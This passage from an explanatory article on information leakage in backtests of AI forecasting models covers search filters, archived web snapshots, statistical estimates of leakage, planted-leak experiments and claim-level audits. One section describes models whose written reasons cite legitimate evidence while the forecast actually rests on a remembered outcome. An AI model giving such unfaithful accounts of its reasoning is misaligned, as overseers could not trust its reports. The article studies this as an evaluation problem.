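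The score fell from 0.224 with Tavily's recorded results to 0.080 with Exa searches repeated after the outcome, so part of the fall could come from the change of service. With Tavily used both times, the score fell from 0.224 to 0.137. The change of service probably explains little of Exa's result, because when Gemini forecast the full set from recorded results, it scored 0.213 with Exa and 0.218 with Tavily. The much larger fall to 0.080 is therefore mainly leakage.

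Serper's score of 0.194 is not significantly better than the recorded 0.224. This comparison may understate the leakage, because Gemini scored only 0.255 on the full set with Serper's recorded results. ForecastGym's rule that hides results with later dates probably also removed the 12% that Serper's filter missed. A developer who relied on the filter alone would not have had that protection.

These leaks appeared within weeks, so using recent questions does not make date-filtered search safe. But the rates may be unusually high. Of the 60 questions, 44 were about sports or culture, and many websites publish a final score. The last recording was also close to the event, which left little time for other news. Fewer pages would state the outcome of a slow diplomatic process outright.

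Using the recorded evidence, every model did worse than the market. At the last recording before each event, the market scored 0.176 and the best of the four main models scored 0.217. Gemini scored 0.137 and 0.080 on the filtered results, both better than the market's score, which should itself make a developer suspicious of those results.

### A snapshot of the wider web

A search company can also keep old copies of pages and sell access to them by date. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) used such a service from Exa in testing AI agents on long engineering tasks. The agents could search the web only as of 1 October 2026. When they opened a page, the service returned the text stored on or before that day, and it did not show the live page if there was no stored copy.

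Cole and colleagues report that the service returned none of 1,100 items created after the chosen dates. In a review of content, 3 of 300 searches for research papers and 1 of 300 searches for code libraries returned material that was too new or impossible to date.

In a check on 150 resolved Polymarket questions, a model that used the stored pages did as well as the market price at each question's cutoff. When search results were filtered only by publication date, the model beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score. This improvement is consistent with the leakage in ForecastGym, where a model with date-filtered results also beat the market.

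Matching the market does not prove that the stored pages were free of leaked information. Models given controlled evidence did worse than the market in both ForecastGym and Forecast-Dojo, so matching it is a better result than expected. A stronger model, easier questions or a small leak could explain the difference. Cole and colleagues do not name the model or give a margin of error.

The snapshot does not restore the old ranking. In another test, it slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search does. This bias may matter little for an engineering task, but a forecaster could gain from it if articles that correctly predicted an outcome also became more prominent.

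### What frozen evidence costs

The main weakness of archives built from Common Crawl, such as FABench's, is missing sources. Many large news organisations, including Reuters and the Associated Press, block Common Crawl, partly because AI companies use its collections for training. Forecast-Dojo keeps only questions for which a model judged the evidence in its archive sufficient. This makes the test fairer, but a forecaster trained on those questions gets little practice in recognising when it knows too little.

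Some evidence never appears in articles. One ForecastGym question asked whether an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week. All four search services returned projections of at most 46,000, while the market probability of passing 50,000 was 99%. The album sold 61,000. Traders may have had sales or streaming data that the search results did not include.

Recorded searches also limit what a forecaster can learn, because it cannot ask anything the original queries did not cover. Tao and colleagues examined cases where the models trailed the market by more than 0.1 in Brier score. The most common cause was public information missing from the recorded results. Usually another service had returned it, or the model that planned the queries had never searched for it. Misreading the available evidence accounted for about a third as much of the gap as missing information did. A developer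 who wants to test a better way of searching has to record new results on new questions.

The recordings have to start before the outcome and continue while the question is open. In ForecastGym's second collection, 71% of the web addresses were new, and in every later collection more than 40% were. A single collection would have missed most of what became public. If a recording fails or comes late, nobody can recreate it, so ForecastGym marks it as missing.

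ForecastGym's 14,377 search requests cost about $130, or less than a dollar per question. Collecting pages more widely takes far more storage. A training set as large as OpenForecaster's would need over 500 million stored pages at FutureSearch's rate of 10,000 or more addresses per question. Questions on related events could share pages, but the number would still be large. A general archive needs less storage because all questions use the same articles.

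A frozen archive also becomes less useful for testing new models as developers train them on later text. Forecast-Dojo's test events ended by May 2026, and all 12 models in its comparison had a cutoff or release date before the test period began in March. By the time the paper came out in September, the training data of GPT-6 Astra covered part of that period and that of Claude Opus 5.5 covered all of it, going by their stated cutoffs. Either model might therefore have memorized outcomes, even though the archived articles had not changed.

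ForecastGym applies a stricter rule, ranking a model only on questions collected after the model's release. GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September 2026, after the first set of questions had resolved, so Tao and colleagues report its score but do not rank it. The model showed no sign of knowing the outcomes, since its stated cutoff was April and it did worse than a constant forecast of 50% when given no evidence.

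Expiry forces developers to train older models. Forecast-Dojo's training events run from June 2025 to February 2026, and both AlphaBet and the fine-tuned Qwen3 model started from weights released in July 2025. To train a model released in September 2026 under the same rule, a developer would need questions that opened after that date and evidence stored before those questions resolved. Common Crawl may supply the news articles later, but the developer would have to record any search results as the events unfolded.

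## Measuring how far leakage raised a score

Many published backtests had neither frozen evidence nor a model older than the questions. Their scores are still in use, so it helps to estimate how much leakage improved them. The obvious method, comparing a model's score on questions that resolved before its knowledge cutoff with its score on later ones, can mislead because the two groups may differ in difficulty. A forecaster that gives the right probability for a coin toss has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while one that gives the right probability of rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die has 0.0475, though both are equally skilled. If the older questions include more easy ones, the model will score better on them even without leakage.

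The groups also differ in how far ahead the model has to forecast. Without search, a model has almost no information from after its cutoff, so a question that resolves a year after the cutoff is much harder to forecast than one that resolves a month after it. Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency.

Zhang and Stadie tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so none of the outcomes should have been in the training data. They split each model's questions into an older and a newer half and compared its Brier score with the human crowd's on each. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so the usual check would have wrongly flagged all four for leakage. When every model was limited to questions from March to July 2026, the gaps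 shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

### Estimating the score without leakage

For each question, Zhang and Stadie record the gap g between the model's cutoff and the resolution date. A negative g means the question resolved before the cutoff, so the model may have learned the outcome. They also record x, the crowd's forecast before resolution, as a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the model. A question the crowd puts at 50% is usually harder than one it puts at 97%.

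Let m(x, g) be the model's average Brier score on questions with a given x and g, and let m₀(x, g) be its honest loss, the score it would have had with legitimate information only. The effect of leakage is

B = average of m₀(x, g) − m(x, g) over questions with g < 0.

A backtest measures m but not m₀. If a model's loss on the exposed questions is 0.15, its honest loss could be anything from 0.15 to 1, so B could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Zhang and Stadie prove that more questions cannot narrow this range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a backtest is free of leakage, because the honest loss on the older questions could still be higher than the measured loss.

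Estimating B therefore requires outside information. One option is a control model whose cutoff comes before all the questions, so that it cannot have learned any of the outcomes. The change in its score from the older to the newer questions shows the effect of recency alone. Any further change in the tested model's score counts as leakage:

B = (tested model's later score − its earlier score) − (control's later score − its earlier score).

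This is the difference-in-differences method from economics. Adding B to the tested model's earlier score gives a leakage-adjusted score. The next table illustrates the calculation with invented numbers, and both groups of questions have the same mix of crowd forecasts.

| | Brier score before the tested model's cutoff | Brier score after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
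| Well-matched control | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Weak control | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With the well-matched control, leakage accounts for 0.04 of the raw gap of 0.08, and the adjusted score is 0.18. The weak control does little better than guessing on either group, so its score barely changes with recency. Using it would raise the leakage estimate to 0.07 and the adjusted score to 0.21. The control's leakage-free score has to change between the two groups by the same amount as the tested model's, although the control can be less accurate overall. Nobody can fully check this, because the tested model's leakage-free score on the older questions is unknown.

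If no suitable control exists, a developer can use regression discontinuity, which here means checking for a jump in the Brier score at the training cutoff. Without leakage, accuracy should worsen gradually as questions resolve later. The model can have memorised outcomes only from before the cutoff, so a jump there points to leakage. This method measures leakage only near the cutoff, and it can miss some even there because events from the last weeks before the cutoff have had little time to enter the training data.

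A model does not have to remember an outcome fully to gain from it. Zhang and Stadie treat a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast h and the outcome y:

p = (1 − w)h + wy.

Here w is the strength of the leak, from 0 to 1, and the leak improves the Brier score by (h − y)² × w(2 − w). If the honest forecast h is 30% and the event happens (y = 1), the honest score is 0.49. A leak with w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 65% and improves the score to about 0.12. That improvement is three quarters of the gain from knowing the outcome. The formula implies that leakage helps most on surprising outcomes, so the average rate of contaminated questions is a poor guide to the effect on a score.

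### Tests with planted leaks

To check their methods against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on text that included news-style documents about resolved questions. Both copies saw the same text, except that the second copy's documents had the outcomes removed. The second copy therefore gained similar background knowledge without learning the answers.

On questions with no planted documents, the two copies of the model scored almost the same. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 copies of the document improved it by 0.063. With 64 copies, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted the general pattern but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

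The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 in the copy with the answers and 0.012 in the copy without them, so the method detected the leak. But the planted outcomes had improved the average score by only 0.024, less than half the jump. The jump was larger partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were No, which made the model lean towards No on every question. This did little harm on the earlier questions, where few outcomes were Yes, but it worsened scores on the later ones, where 35.5% of outcomes were Yes. The jump therefore included some harm after the cutoff as well as the benefit before it.

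Difference-in-differences recovered the true effect almost exactly in Zhang and Stadie's simulations. However, they generated the simulated forecasts with their own mixture formula and gave the method a clean comparison group, which is the hardest thing to find in practice.

### Results for current models

Zhang and Stadie then applied difference-in-differences to five models, using 265 questions that resolved before July 2025 and 1,207 that resolved later. GPT-5 served as the control. A positive gap means the model did better relative to the crowd on the older questions.

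| Model | Raw gap | Gap after subtracting the control's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 |

None of the adjusted gaps is significantly above zero. The gaps for GLM and DeepSeek are significantly negative, which would mean that leakage had made their forecasts worse. Zhang and Stadie think it more likely that using GPT-5 as the control overcorrects. If so, the overcorrection could also mask real leakage in the other models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as a deliberately weak control, the estimate for Qwen rose from 0.020 to 0.055.

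These results do not rule out leakage. The test could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. Qwen's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have learned outcomes from both before and after July 2025. Leakage that improved scores equally in both groups would cancel out in the comparison.

Zhang and Stadie did find one sign of leakage, in GPT-5.5. As a control, they used forecasts that ForecastBench had archived while its questions were still open, which could not contain later information. GPT-5.5's advantage over the archived forecasts of GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). However, only 60 of the questions in this comparison resolved before the cutoff, and the planted leaks show that such a drop can be twice the real benefit. A comparison with models from other companies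 gave a drop of 0.034, which was not significant, but those models had cutoffs in January 2026 and might have memorised the same outcomes.

### Auditing the reasons for a forecast

An estimate for a whole backtest does not show which forecasts leaked. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) audit the written rationale behind each forecast. They use a language model to split the rationale into single, verifiable claims. They then search for the earliest date on which each claim was public, and count it as leaked if that date is after the forecast date. They treat vague dates cautiously, so a claim about "2023" gets the date 31 December 2023.

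Some leaked claims matter more than others. To weight them, the audit reruns the model with different subsets of the claims and measures how the forecast changes. A claim's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average change it causes across every order in which the claims could be added. With 15 claims there are 32,768 possible subsets, so the audit tests a sample. If φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 otherwise, the leakage rate is

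Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|.

For example, a rationale might have four claims with influences of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The rate is 60% if only the most influential claim leaked and 10% if only one of the least influential did, although a quarter of the claims leaked in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues also use claim checking to prevent leaks, in a method called TimeSPEC. A model searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons. A supervisor checks each claim and rejects any that contain leaked information, and the model runs new searches to replace them. After a second check, the model makes its final forecast from a prompt that contains only the question and the approved claims.

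They tested search and claim checking separately and together on 1,942 questions that resolved before all three models' cutoffs. Each cell shows the leakage rate, then the Brier score.

| Method | Search | Claim checking | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | No | No | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Self-correction | No | Yes | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
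| Date-filtered search | Yes | No | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | Yes | Yes | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

Search improved every model's score but also raised its leakage rate. On another 827 questions, which resolved after all three cutoffs, leakage rates were 16.7% to 18.5% with date-filtered search and 0.6% or less without search. The models could not have memorised those outcomes, so the leaked claims must have come almost entirely from the retrieved pages. This agrees with the audit of date filters by El Lahib and colleagues.

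Zhang and colleagues conclude that search and claim checking are both necessary. Their results support this best for Qwen, where TimeSPEC kept about 70% of the improvement from search while removing most of the measured leakage. For Claude, TimeSPEC scored no better than the date instruction alone and had nearly the same leakage rate. TimeSPEC also removes leaked claims with much the same procedure that is later used to measure them, so the measurement would tend to miss the leaks that TimeSPEC missed.

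### When the written reasons are not the real ones

The audit covers only what the model wrote. A model that remembers an election result can cite old polls and party loyalty as its reasons, and every claim will pass. This may partly explain the low leakage rates without search, since all 1,942 questions had resolved before the models' cutoffs. Li and colleagues found the same pattern. The reasoning almost always passed a check for mentions of later events, but scores were still better on old questions.

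Shapley values divide up only the difference between the forecast made with all the claims and the forecast made with none, so they do not solve the problem. A model that remembers that an event happened might forecast 90% before seeing any claims and 92% after seeing them all. The audit would then cover only the two-point increase and miss the memory behind the initial 90%.

TimeSPEC's final step has a similar gap. The model makes the forecast with the same weights, which may contain the outcome, so unchecked knowledge could still affect the answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that it cannot, because the prompt contains only approved claims. The audit also would not detect ranking leakage.

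A test from finance avoids the rationale altogether. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, first ask a model whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given day, without giving it any news. It can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The lookahead propensity (LAP) is the probability that it claims to know:

LAP = P(up) + P(down).

They then have the model judge from a headline whether the news is good or bad for the share price, and test whether these judgements predict returns better when LAP is high:

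return = β₁f + β₂LAP + β₃(LAP × f) + error.

f is the model's judgement, coded as 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. A positive β₃ suggests that some of the apparent skill comes from memory. On 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, the estimates for Llama-3.3-70B were β₁ = 0.141 and β₃ = 0.162. Its judgement was therefore more than twice as strongly related to the return when it expressed certainty about the price movement as when it expressed no knowledge of it.

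Memory may not explain all of that difference. Events that a model remembers tend to be widely reported, and major news may move prices more predictably. Gao and colleagues show that the result is not just an effect of the model's confidence in its judgement, but this does not rule out an effect of the event's importance. The model's training cutoff was December 2023, but average LAP had fallen to 0.016 by that year, so the model remembered little about the last year of its training data.

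### An audit that found nothing

A simple audit may find no leaks because it checks only for obvious ones. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a model to assess each piece of evidence separately and a formula to combine the assessments. To check for leaks, they compared the date on every retrieved page with the question's cutoff and searched the text for phrases that seemed to come from after the resolution or to reveal the answer. They found no violations and no suspected leaks.

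The date check could hardly have found any leakage, because the search had already been limited to material dated before the cutoff. A page updated without a new date would have passed both the search filter and the date check. The phrase check might catch a sentence announcing a winner, but not a new row in a table, a revealing omission or ranking leakage.

Chen and colleagues chose models with cutoffs before the questions' dates, which deals with memorised outcomes better than either check could. Leakage was also a smaller concern for 190 of their 347 tasks, which they adapted from ordinary research questions whose answers already existed. For the other 157, which were forecasting tasks, planting known leaks and counting how many the audit caught would show how reliable its clean result is.

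### FiveThirtyNine and the retest

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting system that combined GPT-4o with web search. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) described it as better than experienced human forecasters and about as good as crowds of them. The Decoder reported in *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts* that it had outperformed the expert crowd on Metaculus.

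The evidence was a backtest with date-limited search, and critics objected within days. Gwern Branwen argued that the date filter could not keep out later information. Danny Halawi, lead author of *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, questioned the assumption that GPT-4o knew nothing from after October 2023. He pointed out that the model knew Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives, which happened late that month and was the subject of a question in the Metaculus data. This shows that the model could have learned outcomes from a month that a tester might treat as safe. It does not prove that the stated cutoff was wrong, because "October 2023" could include the end of the month.

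Halawi then ran FiveThirtyNine's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The system had a Brier score of 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141, according to his results as quoted in *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The system trailed the crowd by 0.054 and beat a constant forecast of 50% by about the same amount. Some participants wanted an independent check of the retest. Another objected that Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, but here the system and the crowd answered the same questions.

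This is strong evidence against the original claim, but it does not measure how much leakage had helped. The two tests used different questions, and the second set may have been harder for the system. The retest was also a backtest with the same search method, so leaked pages could have improved the system's score of 0.195 too. If they did, its real disadvantage was larger than the retest showed.

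### What live evaluation adds

Live evaluation, which ForecastBench uses, would have tested the claim without any risk of leakage. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, contrasts it with earlier tests built from questions whose answers were already known. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports ForecastBench scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

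A model can score better in a backtest than on live questions for reasons other than leakage. The live questions may be harder, or the model's knowledge may be more out of date when it answers them. To isolate leakage, a developer can save a model's live forecasts and later backtest the same model on the same questions. ForecastGym applied this idea to evidence by repeating searches.

When a model's live forecasts are compared with a later rerun, both runs need the same settings. Zhang and Stadie reran DeepSeek-V3.1 on 908 questions it had forecast live, and it scored 0.016 worse the second time. Leakage would normally have improved the score, so the difference probably came from the prompt or other settings. A difference like this could easily hide leakage that improved the score by a similar amount.

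Luck can also strongly affect the results of small live tests. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation for a tournament of 50 questions in which one forecaster gives the exact probabilities and another adds substantial noise to them. The noisy forecaster would win 24% of the time.

The number of questions needed depends on the gap between the forecasters, d, and on how much their difference in score varies from one question to the next. If s is the standard deviation of that difference, detecting the gap with a probability of 80% at the usual 5% significance level takes roughly

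n = (2.8s / d)².

Two forecasters whose probabilities are 20 points apart on questions with even odds have an s of 0.2. The next table uses that value for every comparison, so its numbers are rough.

| Comparison | Gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine and the crowd in Halawi's retest | 0.054 | 110 |
| GPT-4.5 and superforecasters on ForecastBench | 0.020 | 780 |
| The trained agent and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Do Your Own Research* | 0.002 | 78,000 |

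Halawi's 324 questions were therefore probably enough to show that the crowd did better. Real tests usually need more questions than the formula gives, because one election or war can decide many of them. Giving both forecasters the same questions reduces the number needed, but the formula already assumes this.
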